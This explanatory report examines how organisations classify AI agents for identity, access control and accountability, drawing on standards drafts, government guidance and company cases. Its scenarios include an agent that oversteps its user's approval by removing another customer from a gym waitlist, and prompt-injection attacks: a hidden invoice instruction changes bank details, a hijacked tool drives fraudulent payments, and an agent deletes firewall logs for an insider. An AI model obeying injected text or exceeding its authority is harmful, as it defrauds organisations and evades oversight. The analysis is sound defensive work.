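# Are AI agents employees, scripts or delegated infrastructure identities? Classifying agents for accountability

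## What is being classified, and why does the label matter?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and uses the results to choose the next action. A tool is anything outside the model that the software can call, such as a document store, an email system or a payment service. Before an organisation gives an agent access to such systems, it has to record the agent as a member of staff, a program, an account that programs use, or a machine identity acting on authority delegated by a person or organisation. This choice affects what the agent may do, whose name appears in the logs, who supervises it and how to switch it off.

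Standards bodies have not settled the matter. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how an enterprise might identify an agent, what information the identity should carry, and whether it should last or change with each task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a session notice from the digital identity conference Identiverse. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gives its status as "soliciting comments". The project's terminology has also changed from "AI agents" to "SI agents", where SI stands for super intelligence.

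### One cycle of an agent

Suppose that Maria, who works in accounts payable, types an instruction: check the new invoice from the paper supplier against the order, and queue it for payment if the two match. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, break an agent's work into numbered steps. Their text is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the engineers who write internet standards, and has no standing as a standard itself. Maria's request would pass through the steps like this:

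1. The request reaches the agent. A scheduled job or another agent could start the work instead, and some agents start without any request.
2. The agent sends the language model its context, which is everything the model has to go on: Maria's words, the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier steps.
3. The model returns output that selects a tool, for instance a request to fetch invoice 4471.
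4. The agent calls the tool, here the document store.
5. The store returns the invoice, and the agent adds its text to the context. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat, perhaps with the purchase order and after that the payment queue, until the model or the agent's own code determines that the task is over.
6. The agent reports back to Maria.

The model in this arrangement only produces output, and the program around it calls other systems. Kasselman and colleagues insist on this division and say the model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because hostile text could manipulate it into disclosing them. The classification should therefore cover the program, model and permissions together.

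Nobody wrote the sequence of calls in advance. Maria supplied a goal and a developer supplied the tools, but the model's output determined which tool was called next. The invoice's text was also in the model's context, so it partly determined that choice. If a fraudulent supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to change the bank details, the agent may follow it. Security engineers use the term "prompt injection" for text in an agent's input that causes it to follow instructions its user did not give.

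Even without an attacker, the instruction leaves a good deal open. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity-standards body, contrasts agents with ordinary software, where a click on a button is a clear and auditable sign of what the user wants. When someone uploads a scanned invoice with a voice command, the agent has to work out both what the user means and how much authority the request gives it. In an Australian case from August 2026, which Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recounts from a news report, an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had asked for the task but had not explicitly approved that way of doing it, and the agent could not undo the removal. The user chose the goal, but no person chose to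 remove the other customer in the way that someone pressing a "remove" button would have.

Definitions of an agent differ on borderline cases. South counts a chat window that can call tools as an agent, while Booth and colleagues exclude systems that only retrieve documents to improve an answer. Some agents can also create sub-agents for parts of a task, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One request from Maria may therefore set several agents to work.

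### Four checks on one action

Reading invoice 4471 is a single action, and a well-run document store puts it through four checks.

In identification, an agent claims a name by presenting an identifier that no other actor has. Kasselman and colleagues want each agent to have exactly one primary identifier that stays the same for as long as the identity exists, because permissions and logs both depend on it.

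Authentication means proving that name. A person might type a password, and a program can sign a message with a cryptographic key. Developers in a hurry often give an agent an API key instead, which is a fixed string that a service accepts from whoever sends it. Fisher and Galluzzo argue in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agent identity, that such a key therefore does not prove identity. South notes that when an agent works for a user such as Maria, authentication has to cover both the agent's software and the user, including her intention to grant particular permissions.

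Authorisation is the decision about whether an actor may perform a particular action on a particular object. Permission to read an invoice differs from permission to alter one, a difference that Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* illustrated with READ and WRITE. The usual rule, least privilege, is to grant only the permissions a task requires. This is easy enough for one invoice but harder for Maria's whole request. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

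Audit is the record that remains afterwards. Kasselman and colleagues set a minimum for it:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system that delegated authority, if there is one
- the resource, the requested action and the decision
- the time, with a number linking the entry to the rest of the transaction
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

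An entry for the invoice would therefore record that the accounts agent, acting for Maria, sent the store a request to read document 4471 at 10:42, and that the store allowed it. It would not record why the model's output called for that document. Booth and colleagues list tamper-proof logging of an agent's intent as an open question.

### Users, scripts, service accounts and workloads

In access control, a principal is any person or program that a system can identify and grant permissions to. Lawyers use the same word for the person an agent acts for. The accounts agent can therefore be a principal in the access-control sense, while its principal in the legal sense would be Maria or her employer.

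A human user is a principal who chooses each action as she takes it. Nobody can predict exactly what she will do, and organisations manage this with training, supervision and the prospect of consequences. Their identity systems also assume she will stay for a while. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes the expected pattern as an employee who joins, works for years and leaves through a governed process, and notes that an agent may exist for minutes.

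A script is a program whose possible steps a person chose and wrote in advance, perhaps months before it ran. The input can determine which branch the program takes, but a reviewer can read all the branches beforehand. Much of the older automation works this way. Identiverse's *Why AI-driven automation is forcing identity systems to rethink delegation* (2026) gives the example of a deployment pipeline, which calls a defined set of interfaces to put new software into service.

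A service account is an account for software rather than a person, and its permissions usually stay in force until someone changes them. The account itself makes no decisions. Using one assumes that the software will keep doing the same few things, so the permissions that suited it last year will still be suitable.

A workload is a running piece of software that needs to prove its identity to other systems. Software counts as a workload regardless of who chose its steps or how predictable they are. Kasselman and colleagues can therefore define an agent as a workload that interacts repeatedly with a language model, without implying that it behaves like a script. People who write standards disagree about whether a workload's identity is enough for an agent.

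These terms overlap. A program that copies invoices every night is written as a script, becomes a workload when it runs, and may log in through a service account. Calling an agent a script is a claim about its behaviour, while calling it a service account is a claim about how it holds its permissions, so someone could accept one and reject the other.

An agent's actions come from model output during the run, within limits that people set. Its predictability depends heavily on those limits. An agent that can only read invoices and return a total is mostly predictable, even if its wording varies. If it also has a browser and a company payment card, the range of possible actions becomes very large.

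### Which software acted, on whose authority, and who answers for it

When Maria logs in with her own password and approves a payment, her name is all an investigator needs. She approved it, her job gave her the authority, and she will have to explain it if it was wrong. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* treats these facts together in its definition of a principal, the entity that receives authorisations and is "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". This does little harm when the principal is a person with a private password, but an agent can carry out an action that someone else authorised and a third party has to explain, and the word "identity" tends to hide that.

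Attribution begins with identifying which software acted. South reports that logs often fail to show even this, because a call an agent makes on a user's behalf looks the same as one the user makes directly. This results from impersonation, where an agent acts with the user's credentials, so other systems can identify only the user.

Delegation means giving an agent limited authority while keeping it identifiable as a separate actor. Engineers commonly express this grant in a token, a digital credential that specifies who may do what, usually for a limited time. The delegator is the person or organisation whose authority the agent uses in a given task. A complete attribution names both the agent and the delegator.

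Accountability is a person's or organisation's duty to explain an action, correct it and bear its consequences. Maria may have delegated the invoice check, but someone else probably decided whether the company should run the agent, what it could access and when to retire it. The agent's owner is the named person who makes those decisions. Legal liability is a separate matter for courts and statutes.

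A hypothetical case in guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate shows why attribution, authority and accountability are separate questions. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow both. The deletion is easy to attribute to the agent, which acted on its own authority because the insider had none to delegate. The insider is clearly accountable, but so is whoever granted the broad access and let people outside the IT group give the agent orders.

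Even correct attribution can mislead. In another of the agency's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses it to make the agent alter contracts and approve payments. Because the trusted agent did perform those actions, the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation notices late. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, describes two industry coalitions pressing NIST on much the same point. They want records that attribute actions and distinguish human intent from agent execution, so that an organisation can reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility.

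### The candidate labels

Each label implies a different view of who or what chooses an action and where the authority for it comes from. The last column lists typical defaults, which vary between organisations.

| Label | Who or what chooses the action | Source of authority | Typical defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The agent, within a role | The role | A manager, a start and end date, periodic access reviews |
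| Script | The person who wrote the steps | The account that runs it | Code review, testing, a version history |
| Service account | The software behind the account | Permissions attached to the account | A standing password or key, access until someone removes it |
| Delegated infrastructure identity | A language model, within set limits | A named person or organisation | Its own identifier, limited and revocable authority, logs naming agent and delegator |

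In this report, "delegated infrastructure identity" is a name for a position to test, not an established standard term. It combines two claims. The organisation's own systems issue the agent's identity, as they would for any other workload ("infrastructure identity"), and the agent's authority comes from a named person or organisation that can limit it and take it back ("delegated"). The closest term in use is probably "Delegated Agent Identity", which NHI Mgmt Group, a publisher on machine identities, uses for an arrangement meant to keep an agent's authority from becoming anonymous or permanent.

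One of these claims can be true of an agent without the others. South describes an "Enhanced Service Account", in which the organisation treats the agent as a service and adds details such as the model and version to the agent's identity token. This satisfies the claim about the issuer but does not specify where the agent's authority comes from. South's "Delegated User Sub-Identity" instead derives the agent's identity from a user's session, so the authority is clearly the user's, but the identity also depends on the user. An agent running under Maria's login has her authority but no separate identity.

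### What a label brings with it

A label has its practical effect through settings that nobody chose. Fisher and Galluzzo describe developers who install an agent on their own machine and run it under their local account, which lets the agent do anything the developer may do. Probably no one decided to give it all that access; it came with the account. An API key also often gives broad access to a service and stays valid for a long time. If the agent were classified as an employee instead, someone would be prompted to ask who manages it, or to ask for the code if it were classified as a script.

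Most organisations have few labels for agents. Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users*, an article from a company that sells identity software, argues that identity systems offer two, the human user and the backend service, and that whoever deploys an agent has to pick one. An opinion piece in SC Media, a security trade publication, makes a similar observation about how security teams classify agents. In a workshop paper, Kalyanasundaram (2026) proposes another label, "first-class identity principals", for agents that organisations would administer, authenticate, authorise and audit by extending existing standards.

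An organisation can override these defaults, but only if someone thinks to do it. It can call its agent an employee and still issue it a credential that expires within the hour, or it can appoint a manager for a service account. In the procurement scenario, the organisation evaluates the agent's permissions once, at deployment, and the agent still holds all of them when the attacker arrives.

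## What follows from treating an agent as an employee?

Organisations already manage employees, whose actions nobody scripts in advance. An employer checks a candidate's history, gives her a role and a manager, reviews what she can access, and closes her accounts when she leaves. An organisation that classifies an agent as an employee can apply the same controls, which most managers already understand. However, each control relies on something about people that may not be true of an agent.

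### The case for the comparison

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the CES technology show in January 2025 that agents were "the new digital workforce". TelecomTV's *Nvidia CEO ushers in the ‘agentic AI’ era* reports his prediction that every company's IT department would become "the HR department of AI agents" and would "maintain, nurture, onboard and improve" them. He had compared agents with new staff a few months earlier at the Dreamforce conference, where, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he also expected them to augment human workers rather than replace them. Nvidia's chips run a great deal of AI, so Huang has a commercial interest in companies using many agents. His prediction still contains a practical suggestion, that IT departments should prepare agents for their work and keep improving them, as personnel departments do for people.

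Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, an opinion article in Harvard Business Review, argues that companies miss much of AI's value because they have not reorganised work around it. He thinks treating agents more like employees would make leaders define each agent's role and boundaries, evaluate it regularly and decide which tasks stay with people. He also expects staff to accept an agent more readily when they can see what it contributes. A source at the talent-management platform Criteria similarly told Fortune (2025) that companies should manage agents as rigorously as they have long managed people. Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, also sees a resemblance between delegating to an agent and delegating to a person.

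Some reasons for calling an agent an employee have little to do with control. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, most of them from the research institute of the consultancy BCG, report that leaders hope the label will make the technology feel less foreign to workers or signal the company's ambitions to investors and customers.

### Companies that have tried it

BNY, a large American bank, manages some of its AI agents much as it would employees. By the middle of 2025 it had created two "personas", one to clean up code and one to validate payment instructions. Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal interview with the bank's chief information officer, describes agents with direct managers and their own logins. The bank kept each instance of a persona within a narrow team to limit its access to information. An agent could write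 a patch for a vulnerability it found, but according to Fast Company (2025) it needed a human manager's approval to apply it.

BNY's number of digital employees then grew quickly. In October 2025, Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported more than 100, which by then had email addresses and performance reviews. NASCUS's *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (2026) gives 134, alongside 48,100 human staff, and quotes the bank's finance chief as saying that a recent fall in human headcount had little to do with AI so far. Business Chief's *BNY CEO* gives 140, each reporting to a human manager.

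One of these agents handles client emails about late payments. According to Microsoft, it reads the email, gauges the urgency, collects records from several systems, drafts a reply and queues it for a human manager to review. OpenAI describes the bank's digital employees as agents with "identities, access controls, and dedicated workflows". Both companies sell AI products and have reason to praise the results, but their descriptions of the set-up agree with the press reports. Apart from the performance reviews, the set-up consists almost entirely of ordinary access controls: a separate login, restricted data and a person who approves the output. BNY could have set up these controls without calling the agents employees, and its experience suggests that an organisation can run them on more than a hundred agents.

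Lattice, an American company that sells personnel software, took the label more literally. On 9 July 2024 its chief executive, Sarah Franklin, announced in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment of AI* (2024) that the company would give "digital workers" employee records. According to 404 Media, Lattice planned to onboard, train and review them "just as any person would be". Rogelberg's *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan to give AI ‘workers’* (2024) reports that technology executives found the plan disrespectful to Lattice's real employees. Three days after the announcement, an update to Franklin's post said the company would "not further pursue digital workers in the product". She later called the affair a "big misunderstanding", according to HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout* (2024). The critics objected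 to the status that an employee record seemed to confer, and the plan ended before anyone learned whether the records would help to control an agent.

The practice of calling AI an employee is no longer confined to a few publicised cases. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The sample came from a professional network and is not representative of companies in general.

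### From vetting to offboarding

Employers vet candidates on the assumption that the person they checked is the person who starts work, and that her past conduct helps to predict her future conduct. An agent has no work history to check, but an organisation can test it on ten thousand old invoices, some of them fraudulent, before it handles a live one, which is more testing than a human candidate would accept. The results apply only to the configuration tested, because a new model version, a reworded instruction or an added tool can change the agent's behaviour while its name stays the same.

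Agents are also harder to vet than employees because they can run as many copies. Twenty copies of an accounts agent start with the same model and instructions, but each fills its context with different documents, and a copy that has read a hostile invoice may act quite unlike the other nineteen. A person's character can change too, but a person doesn't work as twenty copies at once. Vetting an agent has to mean testing it again after every change, and even then the tests cover only the kinds of input the testers thought of.

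A role relies on its holder understanding what the job is for. A human technician with access to the firewall logs may well refuse an outsider's request to delete them, but the patching agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario does not. An agent's job description is text in the model's context, and other text can override it. The role carries over to an agent if someone turns it into permissions. Wiles and colleagues imagine an accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It can match invoices to purchase orders, ask for missing documents and schedule routine invoices for the next payment run, but it cannot release the money until a human manager signs off.

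Training depends on memory. If Maria corrects an employee in March, the employee will usually remember in April and apply the correction to invoices that look a little different. Correcting an agent's output does not by itself change the model. The correction lasts only if somebody adds it to the standing instructions, saves it where later runs will read it, or retrains the model. Every copy of the agent can then receive it at once, but so can a mistaken lesson or one that an attacker has planted in the saved notes.

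Assigning a named manager works for agents with little change, because it relies mostly on the manager, who is a person. She can stop the agent, ask for changes and explain to others what it is for. But the arrangement also relies to some extent on subordinates raising doubts. BNY planned to let its agents contact human colleagues about problems, which works when the model's output identifies the problem.

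An agent is harder to question after the event than an employee. An employee may misremember her reasons or lie about them, but an investigator can interview her and test her story. An agent asked for its reasons produces a new answer from whatever is now in its context, and that answer may not match what determined the earlier choice. If the run has ended and nobody kept its inputs and outputs, the agent has nothing to base an answer on. An investigator therefore needs those records far more than the agent's explanation.

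In an access review, a manager confirms every few months that each employee still needs her permissions. This schedule relies on people changing jobs slowly. A short-lived agent will be gone before a quarterly review, so the reviewer has to examine the template from which the system creates such agents. Reviews work well for long-running agents, perhaps better than for staff, because the logs show which permissions an agent has used and the reviewer can remove the rest without offending anyone.

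Discipline requires a person who has something to lose and knows it in advance. As one manager interviewed by Wiles and colleagues said, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI". An organisation can and should restrict, rewrite or retire an agent after a bad outcome, but the prospect of this does not reliably deter the agent beforehand. An employee has also agreed to a contract that obliges her to keep confidences and follow policy even where no technical setting enforces this. An agent is not a party to any such contract, and whether the organisation is liable for what it does is a separate legal question. *Who Produces?*, a preprint on AI and managerial work, describes a general pattern in which AI takes over production without taking over accountable agency to the same degree. Any control that works on staff mainly by deterrence, such as a usage policy backed by occasional audits,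 therefore needs a substitute that takes effect before the agent acts, like a spending cap or a required approval.

Offboarding is the easiest employee control to apply to agents. A departing employee keeps her knowledge, so the employer relies on her continuing duty of confidentiality. With an agent, the organisation can stop the program, cancel its credentials and delete its saved notes. When people resign, retire or are dismissed, the personnel system closes their accounts, but an agent has no such event to trigger offboarding, so it keeps running if it is forgotten. Somebody has to give it an end date when it starts, keep a list of its copies and scheduled jobs, and name a new owner if the current one leaves.

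### When two agents count as one pair of eyes

Separation of duties means that no one person can carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. Barings, the British bank in Spinellis's title, collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore who also controlled the settlement of his own trades hid enormous losses. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* recommends splitting control in the same way, with two keys in separate hands, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough. Among people, the rule relies on the chance that a second person will notice what the first one missed, and on the risk a dishonest employee takes when she asks a colleague to join in.

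Suppose that a company has one agent prepare payments and another approve them. The agents have different names and different credentials, so the access system sees two principals and the rule appears to be satisfied. But if both run the same model, they are likely to share its weaknesses. Say that each agent misses one fraudulent invoice in twenty. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same fraud in 0.05 × 0.05 of cases, or one in 400. In general, when each agent misses a fraud with probability *p* and the correlation between their mistakes is *r*, the chance that both miss it is

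*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both agents err is about one in 38. It rises to one in 20 with a correlation of 1, when the approving agent catches none of the first agent's mistakes. The error rate is invented, but the formula holds for any rate, and shared mistakes quickly reduce the benefit of a second check.

If both agents read the same invoice, an attacker can hide an instruction in it that reaches both. Using two different models helps somewhat, but an attacker can write text intended to work on both. Letting the approving agent read only the first agent's summary does not solve the problem, because the attacker may already control the first agent. Similarly, an employee who can edit both agents' instructions effectively holds both duties, whatever the access system records.

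The remedy is to make the second check depend on something else. The approving agent could take the supplier's bank details from the company's records instead of the invoice. An ordinary program could refuse any payment to an account that has changed in the past month. Or a person could approve the payment, as in the Heath Ledger example and BNY's review of patches. A person judges independently and has something to lose, so human approval restores much of what the two agents lacked, provided the person actually checks.

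### Does the label change how people check?

Wiles and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment. They gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets, and everyone in the same field saw the same drafts. One group read that they themselves had used an AI tool to produce the drafts. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's organisational chart. The third group read that the author was Alex, a human employee with the same reporting line. Of the 1,261 managers surveyed, 857 took part in the experiment and 813 passed an attention check, which left between 261 and 278 in each group.

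The main measure of checking was an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real errors a manager flagged with the share of her flags that were correct. Across the whole sample, the AI employee label had no statistically significant effect on this score or any other main outcome.

Differences appeared among managers whose own companies already listed AI agents on their charts. For them, the AI employee label had these effects compared with the tool label:

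| Outcome | With the tool label | Change with the AI employee label |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for finding errors | 0.44 | down 0.07, or about 16% |
| Asked for another reviewer when a needless request carried a penalty | 50% | up 22 points, or about 44% |
| Share of accountability the manager assigned to herself | 51% | down 9 points |
| Share of accountability she assigned to the AI system | 19% | up 8 points |

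The human employee label did not produce the same pattern, so the word "employee" alone does not explain it. In the descriptions, managers in the tool group had "recently started" using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and familiarity might lead managers to check less carefully. But Alex the human had also been there for six months, and managers' scores did not fall in his case.

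The subgroup results call for caution. If 23% of the 813 managers came from companies with agents on their charts, the subgroup contained fewer than 200 people, split across three groups. The experiment did not randomly assign managers to such companies, which tend to be larger, although the pattern did not reappear when the researchers divided the sample by company size, industry or daily AI use. The difference between the two kinds of company is reasonably clear for error-finding and clearer still for requests for review, but for accountability it is significant only at the weak 10% level. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the experiment's public registration, lists the outcomes without mentioning a split by organisational chart, and the full analysis plan is not public. The March 2026 draft is also marked preliminary.

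The rise in requests for review can also be read more favorably. Managers who asked for review earned a reward if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost something if they had caught more. Those in the subgroup's tool condition caught 37% on average, so asking was often the right decision. The draft's figures imply that the AI employee label improved the match between the subgroup's requests and its actual performance by about 17 percentage points. With that label, managers checked less well but also sought help when they needed it, which leaves someone else to do the checking.

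Popular accounts have made the finding sound broader than it is. O’Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, reports that people caught 18% fewer errors under the employee label, without mentioning the subgroup. A summary of Kropp and colleagues' *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) does the same. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which describes a July 2026 version of the paper, is more careful. It gives 16% and notes that the label barely mattered for most managers.

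*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that seem at first to show the opposite. Participants judged a human whose two-member team had mishandled bank loans, for instance by discriminating against applicants. In four studies, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants, people assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI system rather than another person. The standardised effects ranged from 0.24 to 0.71, which is small to fairly large. The difference held even when participants imagined themselves as the human being judged. The researchers attribute it to a belief that AI has less autonomy than a person. They did not preregister the studies, and the participants judged written scenarios, not real losses.

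The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while the drop in managers' own accountability came from comparing an AI employee with an AI tool. People may well blame an AI teammate less than a human teammate but more than a tool. Even in the affected subgroup, managers assigned more accountability to themselves than to the AI. For an organisation that relies on a human approver, the fall in error-finding is probably the more worrying result, since a manager can accept full responsibility for a payment and still miss an error in the invoice.

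### The defenders' reply

Advocates of the comparison can answer that they are talking about management and have never claimed that an agent is a person. Fuller, for example, wants clear boundaries, performance standards and gradual introduction, and he keeps humans responsible for oversight and risk. He does not give agents rights or make them answerable for their mistakes, so the objection that agents cannot feel shame or sign contracts does not apply to his proposal.

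The experiment is a better objection, because it did not involve personhood either. ALEX-3 was described as a generative AI system and given a reporting line and a place on a chart, which are management devices. Managers checked less well at companies that already used such devices. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass recounts that when an agent named Kevin makes an error, staff at one company ask why Kevin made the mistake. The question sounds like good management, but it draws attention away from whoever configured Kevin or approved its work.

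Still, the experiment did not test Fuller's full proposal. The managers had no minimum standard of review, and nobody told them they would answer for whatever they approved. Wiles and colleagues recommend both measures, and Wiles told HCAMag that every agent should be "owned by a person" who is responsible when it goes wrong. No one has tested whether such rules would undo the effect of the label. Fuller's hope for easier adoption also lacks support so far, as the label did not increase managers' wish to adopt AI. But about 90% of the comparison group already wanted to adopt it, so there was little room for an increase.

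Fuller and his critics therefore agree on most of the controls: a bounded role, regular evaluation and a responsible human. They disagree about whether to call the agent an "employee", and an organisation can adopt the controls without using the word. If it prefers to keep the word, it should put the approving manager's name on each piece of the agent's work, so that she reads an invoice from ALEX-3 as something she is about to sign.

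## What follows from treating an agent as a script or a service account?

An agent is software, and organisations run a great deal of software without calling any of it an employee. An organisation that treats an agent as software can control it through its code, as it would a script, or through its credential, as it would a service account. Many programs need both kinds of control, but the two kinds rest on different assumptions, and agents don't fully fit either set, for different reasons.

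### Controlling the code and controlling the credential

Suppose a developer wants the program that copies invoices every night to copy credit notes too. In a well-run company, a colleague reviews the proposed change, an automated test runs it on sample files, and someone approves it. The company keeps the old version in case the new one fails. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, has entries for each of these steps, including change control, developer testing and manual code review. Under the change-control entry, which CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces, an organisation approves or rejects each proposed change after considering its effect on security, and records the decision. This procedure depends on the approver knowing roughly what the code will do.

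A service account is the account a program logs in with. Google Cloud recommends a separate one for each application, with a description that names a contact person and only the permissions the application needs. Administrators should disable the account when the application retires. They should also keep an inventory of accounts and keys, look for any that have gone unused for 90 days, and replace keys regularly so that a stolen copy stops working. These steps don't require anyone to read the code, but they assume that the program's needs change slowly enough for a person to keep its permissions up to date.

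Both analogies avoid the trouble over blame that the employee label causes. Nobody would discipline a script for a wrong payment, so the questions go to the people who wrote, approved and ran it. Good records make those people easy to find. Google Cloud advises companies to link each change a deployment pipeline makes to the pipeline's own history, which can show the code review and who approved it. A company can keep the same kind of history for an agent's standing instructions, tools and model version.

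Permissions also restrict software without its cooperation. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026), a post from a company that sells access-control products, describes a demonstration in which an agent investigated a server for signs of an attack. In testing, the model reliably refused to read the server's protected password file. A request to analyse a program's memory map sounded more like ordinary investigation, and after a few attempts the model agreed to try it. The operating system blocked the command because its rules did not let the agent's account run it. One vendor's demonstration cannot show how often models agree to such requests, but the block did not depend on the model refusing.

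### What the reviewer of an agent's code can't see

The code that runs the accounts agent's cycle of model output and tool calls may be short. A reviewer can read every line, along with the standing instructions and the list of tools, and find nothing wrong. But approving the line that calls whichever tool the model selects means approving any sequence of calls. With five tools, there are nearly ten million (5¹⁰) possible sequences of ten calls, before counting the different invoices, amounts and recipients each call might contain.

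An ordinary program can also have millions of paths, but a reviewer can check the conditions for taking each one in the code, such as queuing a payment if the totals match. The main difficulty with an agent is that its choice comes from the model, and nobody can read a model's parameters as a list of conditions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about permissions. An analyst can examine a phone app's code to find out why it needs the camera, but an agent has no fixed program to examine, because it in effect puts together a new one for each task. The same prompt can also lead to different outputs, since the software usually selects each piece of text partly at random.

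Testing fills some of the gap, but it only gives an estimate. If an agent handles *n* test invoices without a mistake, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on similar invoices is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, that is 3 in 10,000, which may well be lower than Maria's error rate. But an attacker can send invoices unlike the test ones and can keep trying. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a safeguard that correctly refuses access 99% of the time and point out that attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting through at least once.

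Version control has a similar limit. A company can restore last month's code and instructions, and often last month's model, but the approved version doesn't include what the agent will read later, such as an invoice that arrives tomorrow. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with software that loads extra code while running, as a web browser does when a page loads scripts from other sites. A browser can identify the address each script came from and restrict what the script can reach. It is hard to establish where an agent's instructions came from, and the available ways of limiting their influence are unreliable.

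Service-account practice already has a rule for this kind of danger. Google Cloud tells administrators not to run code from poorly protected sources on a machine with a powerful service account attached, because any code on that machine can obtain the account's permissions. An agent that reads an invoice may act on it with those same permissions, so the rule ought to cover invoices too, even though they aren't code in the usual sense.

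### Hardy's compiler

Long before language models, engineers knew that a program could misuse its own permissions on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, recounts what Hardy calls "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, offered customers a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a machine can run. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging information. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so its engineers gave the compiler permission to write to files in the compiler's directory and had it store the statistics in one of them.

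Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had no permission to change the billing file, but had learned its name, entered that name as the destination for the debugging information. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let the compiler overwrite the records because it had permission to write to that directory.

Hardy asks who is to blame and has trouble finding a fault in the code. The compiler correctly wrote its output where the user asked. Checking for the name of the billing file would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory, and forbidding the whole directory would have blocked legitimate requests. He says the code was correct when written and became wrong when the engineers added the permission. A code reviewer would therefore have passed the compiler, and an administrator reviewing its account would have found a good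 reason for the permission. The fault came from combining the code with the permission, which neither review would normally cover.

Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and "had no way to keep them apart". Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose which authority to use for each file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use it to write debugging information and use its own capability to write statistics. The user had no capability for the billing file, so he couldn't have passed one on. Hardy worked for a company that was selling a capability-based operating system, but engineers still use his diagnosis.

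David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's remedy works because a programmer can mark which line of the compiler writes statistics and which writes debugging information. An agent's code has no such lines, because the model predicts the next piece of text from everything in its context. Maria's request and the supplier's invoice are both just text there, and nothing reliably ties the resulting tool call to one or the other. Capabilities still help by limiting what the agent can reach. If Maria's request gave it access only to invoice 4471, hidden text could not make it open invoice 4472, though it could still confuse the agent within that access.

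### One invoice and a broad service account

Suppose the accounts agent runs under a service account that somebody created two years ago for a reporting tool. The account has since gained permission to read the document store, edit supplier records, queue payments and send email. The attacker has no account at the company, only the address where suppliers send invoices.

The attacker sends an invoice that looks like the paper supplier's. He has added white text on a white background, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and that its record needs updating before the invoice can be matched. Maria asks the agent to check the new invoice, and the agent fetches it and adds its text to the model's context. The model's next output selects the tool for editing supplier records and fills in the attacker's bank account. The agent's code makes the call, as its reviewers approved it to do. The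 supplier system confirms that the credential is genuine and that the service account may edit records, then makes the change. The agent finds that the totals match, queues the payment and tells Maria that everything is in order.

Identification, authentication, authorisation and logging all worked here, and the log correctly records that the service account edited a supplier record. But someone who could only send an invoice used the agent's permission to change a bank account, which is a form of privilege escalation, and his name isn't recorded anywhere.

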